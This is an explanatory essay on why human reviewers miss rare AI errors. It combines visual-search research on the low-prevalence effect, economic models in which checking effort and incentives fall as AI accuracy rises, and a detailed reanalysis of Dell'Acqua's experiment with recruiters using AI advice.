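Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect and can't overcome it just by telling themselves that the search is important. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 31% of rare tools despite explicit warnings, which supports that view. However, participants faced no penalty for ignoring the warnings, and the reward study suggests that real consequences have more influence.

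### Stricter judgement or a shorter search

Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that rarity changes both the criterion and a quitting threshold, which determines how long people search before deciding that nothing is there. People may therefore look at an error and let it pass because their criterion is strict, or they may quit before they reach it.

Eye tracking provides the best evidence for early quitting. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which, as targets became rarer, people looked at fewer objects in each picture and took less time to answer that no target was there.

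How long people take to find targets also affects how soon they give up when there is none. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers tracked people's eyes and secretly inserted targets at chosen moments. When the targets appeared after two seconds, people abandoned empty displays about 25% sooner than in a comparison experiment without the manipulation. Similarly, a reviewer who has mostly found glaring mistakes may stop reading too soon to find a subtle one.

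But early quitting can't be the only cause, because rarity also affects tasks that involve no searching. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They knew the proportion in advance, and miss rates fell as it rose.

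Forcing people to slow down doesn't solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of searches with common targets and feedback raised detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff object that people forced to slow down may start searching later instead of searching longer.

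*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Early quitting should reduce sensitivity, because people who look at less have less information. The data are consistent with a modest reduction in sensitivity, but the criterion clearly changed more.

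The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons reported enough data to include. A stricter measured criterion also doesn't prove that people judged the evidence differently, because hasty keypresses like those Fleck and Mitroff described would produce the same pattern.

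In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention. They studied 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. If they are right, many of the people in these experiments were not really looking when they missed a target.

But lapses alone don't fit Fleck and Mitroff's data. Someone who daydreams through a quarter of the pictures and answers "no" to those should find about a quarter fewer tools and raise about a quarter fewer false alarms. Between 50% and 2% prevalence, the share of tools found fell by about a quarter, but the false alarm rate fell by more than 90%.

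A strict criterion also limits the value of extra reviewers. In the cell experiment, Epping and colleagues found that majority votes among seven students missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than individual students did. This is because when each person misses more than half of the targets, a majority vote misses even more. If three independent reviewers each miss 90% of errors, a majority vote misses about 97%.

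### From pictures to AI output

Few experiments have varied how often an AI aid makes errors in reading images, checking text or reviewing code, and then counted how many of those errors people catch. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varies the number of errors people see (one, three or five) but measures how much they then bid to use the AI. *Flow-by-Flow* assumes, based on earlier research, that reviewers disproportionately miss rare errors, but does not test this.

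The phone-screen experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer. People with the better aid were more cautious, as we would expect if their criterion had shifted, but the experiment did not measure how many individual errors they caught.

There are good reasons to expect some of this to carry over to written work. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue that people overlook typos for much the same reasons that they miss targets in pictures. The eyes rest on one place for about a quarter of a second, which is too short to identify everything in view, and people think they have seen more than they have. People also miss more targets when looking for a broad category, such as any animal, than for a specific object, especially when the category is rare. A person checking an AI-written summary is usually looking for any kind of error, which is a very broad category.

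The effect may be weaker when people never find out whether they were right. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shifted more when participants received feedback after every answer. In some other experiments without feedback, people instead counted more things as targets as real ones became scarce. Most reviewers of AI output get little feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. But feedback probably matters because it teaches people how rare targets are, and people can know this without it. Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback but already knew that targets were rare, as does a reviewer who has read that a system is 99% accurate.

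Search experiments also make targets rarer while keeping them equally hard to see. But an improving AI may lose its obvious mistakes first, leaving errors that look more like right answers, so the checker's d′ would fall along with the error rate. If the error rate were 1% and a miss were still ten times as bad as a false alarm, a checker following the best possible policy would catch 44% of the errors at a d′ of 2 but under 4% at a d′ of 1.

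## Incentives: why checking pays less as accuracy rises

Even a person with perfect attention and sound judgement can gain little by checking. Checking takes effort on every case but changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. If the AI's error rate falls from one case in ten to one in a thousand, a thorough reviewer does the same work to find a hundredth as many errors. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how a sensible worker responds, and whether the result is more errors or fewer.

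### The return on effort

Consider a worker who earns a reward R for each right final answer and bears the cost of checking. Let effort e equal the catch rate, and let it cost the worker ke²/2. The square makes each further gain in the catch rate more expensive than the last. If the worker never overturns a right answer, their expected payoff per case is

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − ke²/2

A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate ke. The worker does best where the two are equal, at e* = Rp/k, or at e* = 1 if Rp/k is larger than 1. Halving the AI's error rate therefore halves the catch rate. Joint error is p(1 − e*), and with R/k = 2 it comes to p(1 − 2p) for error rates up to one half:

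| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 8% |
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% |

The joint result is worst when the AI errs 25% of the time. Below that rate, every improvement in the AI reduces the number of errors that get through, even though the worker checks less. An AI that errs 10% of the time gives the same joint result as one that errs 40% of the time.

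The AI error rate that produces the most joint error depends on how well the employer rewards accuracy. Joint error peaks at k/(4R), when the AI's error rate p is k/(2R). With R/k = 10, the worker catches every error as long as the AI errs at least 10% of the time, and joint error peaks at 2.5% when the AI errs 5% of the time. Stronger incentives lower the peak, but it then occurs with a more accurate AI.

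A better AI never makes this worker worse off, because they could always keep checking as much as before and collect more rewards. With R = 1 and k = 0.5, cutting the AI's error rate from 40% to 25% raises the worker's payoff from 0.76 to about 0.81 per case, because they save more in effort (0.0975) than they lose in rewards (0.045). But the employer or patient who bears the errors faces 4.5 more per 100 cases. The overall effect is a loss if a right answer is worth more than about 2.2 times what the worker earns for it.

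The model makes the last few errors too easy to catch, so a worker with a bad AI can reach perfect accuracy, which can then fall a long way. In Lijo's calculation, where the last errors are the hardest to find, the share of final outputs with errors stays constant as long as checking is worthwhile, so a better AI never leads to more uncaught errors.

### Handing over the whole task

Sometimes a person must choose between accepting the AI's answer and doing the job themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) calculates when a rational person accepts. They do the job themselves only if their accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of the effort divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. If the effort costs $1 and a right answer is worth $10 more than a wrong one, they should defer to the AI even when they know they would be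 up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds an employer with more at stake than the worker. In its main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. Suppose a worker can't spot the AI's errors and would spend 1.5 units of effort doing the job by hand. Handing the job to the AI lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which loses the worker 1.4 units but saves 1.5 in effort. The worker therefore hands it over and gains 0.1, while the employer loses 2.6 units, saves 0.45 and ends up 2.15 worse off.

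If the AI had succeeded only 60% of the time, the worker would have lost 2.1 units by delegating and would have kept doing the job by hand. Improving the AI from 60% to 65% therefore cuts the success rate from 75% to 65%, because the worker starts delegating. Once the AI's accuracy passes the worker's 75%, unchecked delegation gives better results than the worker did alone.

The switch is abrupt because, for any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of jobs delegated, so the best share is either none or all. Huang and colleagues argue that this could explain why oversight sometimes collapses suddenly. Better checking skills can do harm by leading workers to delegate before they are skilled enough to catch the errors that matter. But in a version of the model where each increase in delegation carries a larger penalty than the last, workers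 delegate only some of the jobs and the switch is gradual.

The paper uses one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases to show how real data would fit the model. The AI alone matched the experts on every finding in 14 cases. The clinician did so in 17 cases when working alone, and in 15 with the AI's help while spending about a third less time. This fits the model, but the clinician's two-case difference could easily be chance.

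### Dell'Acqua's model of confident advice

An AI often indicates how sure it is, so a worker can save effort by checking only the doubtful cases. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The score has density a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) for bad ones, where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score contains no information, and as a approaches infinity it separates good candidates from bad ones perfectly.

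The recruiter combines the score with what they know about candidates in general to get a posterior, the probability that this candidate is good. They can then follow the AI or make an effort to find out the truth for certain. A right decision is worth 1, and the effort reduces the recruiter's payoff by C, which is less than 1/2. Following the AI is right with a probability equal to the posterior or one minus the posterior, whichever is larger, so the effort is worthwhile only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes posteriors towards 0 and 1, so the recruiter looks into fewer candidates.

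Dell'Acqua's central theorem is that the joint accuracy of the recruiter and the AI is U-shaped in the AI's precision. The recruiter is always right at both extremes, investigating everyone when the AI is useless and nobody when it is perfect. Anywhere in between, the recruiter sometimes trusts a confident score that is wrong.

The depth of the U and the location of its lowest point can be calculated, though the theorem gives neither. If half the candidates are good, the recruiter rejects without looking whenever the score is below a cutoff s*, where s*/(1 − s*) = [C/(1 − C)]^(1/(a−1)), and hires without looking when it is above 1 − s*. The joint error rate is then (s*)^a, compared with (1/2)^a for the AI alone. The last column below assumes that an investigation gives the right answer 90% of the time instead of always. C is 0.2 in both cases.

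| AI's own error rate | Candidates investigated, if investigation is always right | Joint error, if always right | Joint error, if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 20% | 45% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.2% | 6% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If effort always reveals the truth, people are as accurate with a coin flip as with a flawless AI, and more accurate than with anything in between. This odd result comes entirely from that assumption. Dell'Acqua acknowledges the simplification and notes that with imperfect effort, the U-shaped curve becomes J-shaped. The last column shows this pattern, with accuracy starting at 90%, dipping to about 86%, then rising well above 90%.

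A dip remains because the recruiter stops investigating slightly too soon from the employer's point of view, accepting a higher risk of error to save C. But the dip is modest and affects AIs that few firms would want to use. An employer choosing between error rates of 10% and 1% should take the better system in either column. Lowering C moves the worst point towards more accurate AIs, as stronger rewards did in the simpler model, and also makes the dip shallower. With C = 0.05 and perfect investigation, the worst AI errs about 11% of the time and joint error is only about 0.7%.

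A second theorem covers recruiters who underrate the AI's confident scores and so investigate candidates that a well-informed recruiter would not. In the model, this can only improve accuracy, because investigation is never wrong. If investigation were right only 90% of the time, it could also reduce accuracy. A recruiter might investigate a candidate on whom the AI is 95% likely to be right, and replace that answer with a less reliable one. Dell'Acqua points out that his assumption excludes such cases. The theorem also does not account for the extra effort.

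### Who should make the final decision

Employers can also influence effort by deciding whether the person or the AI has the last word. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt a well-known economic model of delegation to this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In the model, an employer has many possible projects, most of them bad. One good project is the employer's favourite and another is the worker's. The AI identifies the projects with probability E, without effort, and then picks the employer's favourite. The worker has to make an effort to identify them, succeeds with probability e, and then picks their own favourite.

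If the AI has authority, the worker's findings matter only when the AI fails, so the benefit of effort is proportional to the probability of that failure, 1 − E. If the worker has authority, their findings always count, and effort also helps them avoid the AI's choice, which they like less than their own. They therefore work at least as hard as they would if the AI had authority. In both cases, they work less as the AI improves.

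Suppose the worker's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the employer as the employer's own favourite, while the employer's favourite is worth only 30% as much to the worker as the worker's own. Suppose also that the AI succeeds half the time, the worker's favourite is worth 1 to the worker, and effort e costs the worker e²/2. Under AI authority, the worker succeeds half the time and the employer gets 72.5% of the best possible payoff. Under human authority, the worker succeeds 85% of the time and the employer gets 84%. The employer does better by letting the worker overrule an AI that serves the employer's interests, because the worker then makes more effort to look.

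When the worker and the employer want exactly the same thing, it makes no difference who has authority, and the chance that neither the worker nor the AI finds the project is E(1 − E). This is the simple effort model with R/k = 1. Failure is most likely, at 25%, when the AI succeeds half the time. Below that success rate, the employer would prefer a worse AI, and above it, a better one. Athey and colleagues also show that the employer always prefers a better AI if the worker's interests are far enough from the employer's, or if effort does not respond too strongly to the AI's quality.

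"The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence" sorts AI systems into four types. A "replacement" AI makes the decisions and should be as good as possible, while an "augmentation" AI advises a person who keeps working hard anyway. An "unreliable" AI also makes the decisions, but the employer leaves it weaker than it could be so that people stay alert. An "antagonistic" AI advises a person who makes the decisions, and the employer biases it towards results the person dislikes so that the person works harder to avoid them.

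An AI whose preferences conflict with its user's can motivate the wrong kind of effort. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Susan Athey gives the example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. An unbiased AI might motivate them to read every application, but they would look for arguments for the candidates they already preferred. If the firm lets the AI overrule them, they lose the motivation to read at all.

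### The cost of paying for vigilance

An employer could try to restore workers' effort in checking by paying more for right answers. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI improves, and call the problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

In the simple effort model, let k be $8, so that catching half of the AI's errors costs the worker $1 of effort per case. To make the worker choose that effort, the employer has to set the payment for each right answer, R, so that Rp = $4, where p is the AI's error rate. That means paying $40 for each right answer at an error rate of 10%, $400 at 1%, and $4,000 at 0.1%. The worker puts in the same effort at all three rates, and almost all of the money rewards answers that the AI would have got right anyway.

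At an error rate of 1%, this worker prevents one wrong answer in every 200 cases. Checking takes $1 of effort per case, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than $200 of damage. But the employer has to pay about $398 per case for it, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does almost $80,000 of damage. If the damage is between those two figures, the employer won't pay for checking even though it would prevent more damage than the effort costs.

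A rational firm then has three options, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. It can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The third option makes it cheaper to keep workers vigilant, but the AI also makes more errors for them to miss.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the argument. In their model, the worker knows the error rate p, the employer can't see effort, and pay can't be negative. Their first theorem shows that, to sustain any given level of effort, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. The theorem applies when workers care only about average earnings and the pay rule is linear in the number of right answers, including rules that pay only for answers the employer audits.

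The second theorem covers every payment rule that depends only on which answers are right and never pays less for an extra right answer. This includes bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and payment for agreeing with other workers. The expected payment still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but the guaranteed minimum is much lower. For a worker who cares only about average earnings, that minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. Workers who dislike risk, or who value each extra dollar less than the last, need larger increases.

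The gap between the two theorems matters because better payment rules can save the employer a lot of money. Suppose the worker above handles 100 cases at an error rate of 1% and receives about $657 if every answer is right and nothing otherwise. The worker again chooses to catch half the errors, but the expected payment is about $4 per case instead of $398. The second theorem takes the number of tasks as given, but an employer who judges batches of 1,000 when the error rate falls to 0.1% still pays about $4 per case. The drawbacks are that someone has to verify every answer, and that a worker who does exactly what the employer wants loses the whole bonus about 40% of the time.

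The assumption that pay can't be negative is just as important. If the employer could pay a flat $3 per case and fine the worker $400 for each wrong answer, the same worker would choose the same effort, and the employer would pay only $1 per case on average after fines. Few people earning $3 per case could afford such a fine, so the assumption is realistic for most employees, but less so for a firm that sells checking services and can post a bond. Yin and colleagues avoid the paradox by paying workers to catch deliberately planted errors, whose frequency doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy.

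*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) examines when an employer stops paying for vigilance and redesigns the job instead. In its model, careful work always succeeds, while adequate work sometimes fails. Workers will choose careful work only if the pay for success is at least the difference in effort cost divided by the failure rate of adequate work. If the effort cost is 10 for careful work and 6 for adequate work, and adequate work fails 20% of the time, the minimum pay is 4/0.2, or 20.

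Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes adequate work much easier and careful work only a little easier. If the cost of adequate work falls to 2 and the cost of careful work to 9, the minimum rises to 7/0.2, or 35, even though both have become easier. If the AI also halved the failure rate, the minimum would rise to 70. At some point the employer settles for adequate work at low pay, even when careful work would create more total value. Workers lose the premium they earned for being careful, and the firm's profits can fall too. A better AI can make workers worse off when their employer adjusts the job, but not when their pay is fixed.

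The assumption about effort costs isn't supported well enough. Fahn and colleagues base it partly on studies in which AI helped less skilled writers and customer-service staff the most. Those studies compare different workers, but testing the assumption requires comparing careless and careful work by the same person.

### Do people respond to incentives this way?

Holstein and colleagues tested whether changing the rewards changes behaviour. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images and showed them an AI's answer and confidence level. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus if they solved the image themselves when the AI was unsure.

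| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

People clearly responded to the money, though many also gamed it by asking to solve an image and then repeating the AI's answer. The effects on accuracy are much less certain. They are statistically significant in the paper's weighted tests, but a difference of one percentage point between groups of 60 people, whose scores varied widely, would be unremarkable in an ordinary comparison. The AI's accuracy was also the same for everyone, so the experiment supports the general idea that effort follows rewards, but not the specific prediction that effort falls as p falls.

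*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) comes closer to that prediction. It finds that people put in less effort when the AI is confident, as Dell'Acqua's recruiter would, but that they also give the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrate their own information.

**Unobserved effort.** Employers can often see signs of checking, such as how long a reviewer spends on a page or which files they open, but not the checking itself. If they could observe it, they could pay for it directly, and the AI's error rate would no longer matter. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards widen the range of workers who check what they delegate. But the signs can appear without any checking. Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without taking in the numbers, and the people who repeated the AI's answers for a bonus also appeared to have solved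 the images themselves.

Many professionals check because they care about the result. In the simple model, satisfaction from getting an answer right works like a larger R, and because it is multiplied by p, it fades as errors become rare. A sense of duty to check doesn't fade this way, because people feel it whether or not there is an error to find. If duty alone keeps the catch rate at 30%, the rate won't fall below 30% however accurate the AI becomes. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative holds that professional norms are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the models leave duty out, so they can't show whether that is true.

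Liability for mistakes can be far larger than any bonus, but the chance of incurring it, like the chance of the $400 fine, shrinks with p. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) studies how the law should divide liability between the maker of an AI and a user who may not be paying attention. The threat of liability doesn't always make users check. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court sanctioned a lawyer who had filed citations that an AI had invented.

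Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite that case as an example of someone overestimating the AI. In their model, a worker with limited time sets up each project, lets the AI attempt it, and then chooses how long to review the result. Time saved on one project goes into the next. If the worker knows how good the AI is, a better AI never reduces the number of successful projects.

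That result counts only successes. Suppose setting up a project takes one unit of time, as does a review that catches 63% of errors. In 100 units, a worker without AI completes about 47 projects, of which 32 succeed and 15 fail. With an AI that errs half the time, the best plan in the model is to skip review and complete 100 projects, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail. This is an improvement if failures only waste time, but if they hurt someone, the worker's best plan may be bad for everybody else.

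Mistaken beliefs about the AI can even reduce the number of successes. If the AI in this example errs 71% of the time but the worker believes the rate is only 50%, the worker still skips review and gets 29 successes, fewer than with no AI at all. Qi and Wang show that when workers overrate the AI badly enough, there is always a range in which they produce less with a better AI. Workers who underrate it still gain from improvements, but they review too long and finish fewer successful projects than they could.

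This result differs from Dell'Acqua's theorem that underrating the AI helps because the two models measure different outcomes. Dell'Acqua measures the share of decisions that are right and assumes that investigation always finds the right answer. Qi and Wang count successes in a fixed amount of time, so extra time spent reviewing one project leaves less for others. A hospital might reasonably care more about the share of right decisions, and a marketing department about the total number of successes. Even in Qi and Wang's model, underrating the AI can raise a firm's profit, because the firm pays for the AI on every project and prefers fewer projects done more carefully.

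Knowing the average error rate is also less useful than knowing where the errors are. In the simple model with R/k = 2 and an AI that errs in 5% of cases, a worker who sees every case as equally risky catches 10% of the errors, which leaves a joint error of 4.5%. If all the errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the cases, the AI is wrong half the time there, so the worker catches every error and doesn't check the other cases. The worker chooses to put in ten times as much effort in total, for the same reward per right answer. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative makes the same point about knowing where errors are when it recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

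## The recruiting experiment

Dell'Acqua tested his model's prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters to screen applicants for a software engineering job. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, either alone or with recommendations from an AI whose accuracy was set at random. The results indicate that recruiters gained little or nothing in accuracy when their AI was ten percentage points more accurate. Writers on AI at work often cite the experiment as evidence that a better AI can make its users perform worse, but the results don't support that stronger claim.

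### The task and the pay

The recruiters came from an online platform for freelancers, and all had at least a year of hiring experience. Dell'Acqua advertised the job in the name of an independent consultancy, and a real recruitment agency helped make the wording credible. Recruiters charged their usual hourly rate, which ranged from $5 to $100 and averaged $40.25. They could also earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

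An employer rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, so a recruiter's accuracy is hard to measure. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem by building the applications from the records of people who had taken the OECD's international test of adult skills, which includes a maths section. Recruiters saw each candidate's name and a row of buttons that opened parts of the candidate's biography and CV, but they didn't see the maths score. They had to judge only maths ability and pick everyone above a certain level for an interview, with no limit on how many they picked.

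After each decision, the recruiter also chose one of five levels of confidence. Dell'Acqua had registered two measures of accuracy in advance. One is the share of decisions that were right. The other is a score from 1 to 10 that also takes confidence into account. A right decision scores from 6 to 10, rising with confidence, and a wrong one scores from 5 to 1, falling with confidence.

The work had three phases. Everyone judged the first four applications without an AI. For the next eight, recruiters in three of the four groups also saw their AI's recommendation. Recruiters found out after each of these 12 decisions whether they had been right, and none of the 12 affected their bonus. The last 32 applications came without feedback, and the main results cover only these.

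Dell'Acqua excluded nineteen recruiters who failed a simple attention check. The remaining 162, about 40 per group, made 5,184 decisions. The excluded recruiters were spread evenly across the groups, and including them gives similar results.

### What recruiters knew about their AI

The two imperfect systems came from an earlier experiment, in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict maths ability from the same test data. The stronger AI was the best of these programs and made the right recommendation for about 85% of candidates. The weaker one combined two middling programs and was right for about 75%. The "perfect" AI reported whether the candidate's real score was high enough, rather than predicting it.

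Dell'Acqua told recruiters in advance how good their AI was. Those with the weaker system read that it had been performing "well", had made "some mistakes" on close calls, and was right in about 75% of cases. Those with the stronger system read that it had been performing "very well", had made "a few mistakes" on close calls, and was right in about 85% of cases. The third group read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time.

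### Accuracy

The figures below add Dell’Acqua's estimate of each AI's effect to the average for recruiters who had no AI.

| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy alone | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
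| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the stronger AI, a difference of about a third of one decision over 32 applications. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The 95% confidence interval runs from about four points in favour of the weaker AI to about two in favour of the stronger. An experiment of this size would probably have missed any true difference smaller than about three points.

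So the experiment doesn't establish that the better AI made recruiters less accurate. But even at the end of the interval that favours the better AI, its ten extra points of accuracy raised the recruiters' accuracy by only about two points.

Compared with no AI, the weaker AI produced a gain of 3.1 points and the stronger AI a gain of 2.1, each uncertain by about three points in either direction. Only the weaker AI's gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are too close, given that uncertainty, to show that the weaker AI helped and the stronger one didn't.

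The claim that recruiters did better with the weaker AI depends on the confidence-weighted score, which was 0.21 points higher with that AI (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and for accuracy on the first four applications). Recruiters with the weaker AI made one more correct decision in every hundred, which accounts for roughly a third of the lead. The rest has to come from confidence, but they could have gained it without being any better at knowing when they were right. Someone who is right 75% of the time and feels one level more confident about every decision gains a point on three decisions out of four and loses a point on the fourth, for an average gain of half a point. At that rate, feeling a little over a quarter of a level more confident about every decision would produce the rest of the lead. Recruiters with the weaker AI had spent longer on each application, which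 may be enough to make people feel surer.

### Errors caught and good advice overturned

Recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it in about 15% of cases, roughly five of the 32 applications, and were wrong each time. They had read that it was almost always right and had just used it on eight applications with feedback.

Recruiters with the stronger AI also overruled it too often. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been correct 85% of the time instead of 74.4%, so they must have overruled correct recommendations in at least 10.6 of every 100 cases.

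The follow rates allow a closer estimate. Each decision had only two options, so a recruiter who departed from the AI either fixed an error or spoiled a right answer. With the stronger AI, recruiters departed in 26.1 cases per 100 and ended up with 10.6 fewer right decisions than the AI alone. They must have fixed about 7.8 errors and spoiled about 18.4 right answers. The same arithmetic for both systems gives:

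| Per 100 applications | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 25 | 15 |
| Errors caught | 23.6 | 7.8 |
| Errors missed | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| Wrong decisions in all | 24.6 | 25.6 |

By this calculation, recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors and 52% of the stronger one's. They also missed more errors in total with the stronger AI, even though it made fewer. These results are much better evidence of declining vigilance than the difference in accuracy. The difference in catch rates had almost no effect on the final results because recruiters with the weaker AI also overturned more of its good advice, 31% compared with 22% for the stronger AI.

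However, the follow rate for the weaker AI is suspiciously low. Recruiters without an AI were right 72.3% of the time. If people with that accuracy had ignored the weaker AI, and their mistakes had been unrelated to its mistakes, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time by chance. The recruiters who had the weaker AI agreed with it only 53.1% of the time. People who are wrong on more than a quarter of candidates when working alone also seem unlikely to catch 95% of an AI's errors, especially errors on close calls. If the true follow rate was 61%, the catch rate with the weaker AI would be about 79%. That is still far above 52%, but the difference in missed errors would shrink to about two per 100.

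The better program's remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, so vigilance may not explain all of the difference in catch rates. The control group's decisions on the same candidates would show how much harder those errors were to spot.

Dell'Acqua also uses the random assignment to estimate the effect of recruiters following the AI more often because they had the stronger system, and he concludes that it lowered their performance. For right-or-wrong decisions, the estimate is a fall of 4 points with a standard error of 8, which is not evidence of a fall. The method also assumes that a better AI affects accuracy only by changing how often people follow it, but a better AI also gives better advice. A recruiter who had followed the stronger AI every time would have beaten the group's average by more than ten points.

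The experiment doesn't explain why people overruled an AI they knew to be good, but they may not have wanted to look as if they were leaving the work to a machine. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), concern about appearances made people follow an AI 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew it was 85% accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. A freelancer who charges $40 an hour for professional judgement might have a similar concern.

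### Time and effort

The two AI groups differed most clearly in how long they spent on each application. Recruiters with the weaker AI took about 11.5 seconds longer than those with the stronger AI, far too large a difference to be chance. But most of that gap is between the weaker-AI group and the control group, which was about 10 seconds faster. Recruiters with the stronger AI were only 1.4 seconds faster than the control group, which could easily be chance.

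In this experiment, recruiters with a good AI spent about as long as those with no AI, and those with a mediocre AI spent longer. "Falling asleep at the wheel" suggests, however, that people with a good AI work less than they otherwise would. The model behind the experiment doesn't predict this pattern either, because in the model any useful AI reduces effort. The mediocre AI may have added time because a doubtful recommendation gives the recruiter one more thing to weigh, or sends them back to the CV when they disagree with it. But recruiters with the good AI also had a recommendation to read, so they may have spent a little less time on the CV itself than those with no AI.

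Recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more of each application. They clicked 8.7 times on average, compared with 8.2 for those with the stronger AI, and the gap shrank to less than 0.2 clicks after adjusting for experience and early accuracy. They may have used the extra ten seconds to think harder about the same information, or they may have been distracted. Both groups worked quickly. At 20 seconds each, the 32 applications that counted take about 11 minutes, while the advertisement had said to expect an hour's work for the whole job.

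The extra time also shrank. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 12.5 seconds more than the control group on each of the first 16 scored applications, and 7.8 seconds more on each of the last 16. Their accuracy didn't fall, which Dell'Acqua takes as a sign that they had become more efficient.

### Experience and learning

Dell’Acqua reports that experienced recruiters account for most of the weaker AI's benefit. He asked everyone whether they had considerable experience in recruiting, and whether they had used AI advice in recruiting before. Adding his estimates for each subgroup to its control average gives these rates of right decisions:

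| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less recruiting experience | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| More recruiting experience | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| Less experience of AI advice | 71.9% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 86.2% |
| More experience of AI advice | 72.9% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 80.8% |

Experienced participants did better with the weaker AI, while inexperienced ones did slightly better with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people thinking for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. The last column fits this explanation well, since people who had used AI advice before were right 80.8% of the time with an AI that made no mistakes, compared with 86.2% for everyone else.

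He also writes that experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones with the stronger AI. Those with more recruiting experience were in fact right more often with it (74.2% against 72.4%), but they had been better to begin with and gained less from it.

These subgroup results are fragile. Only 49 of the 162 people had less recruiting experience and only 47 had more experience with AI advice, which leaves about a dozen in each cell of those two rows. The recruiters also rated their own experience after finishing the task, so the AI they had just used could have influenced their answers.

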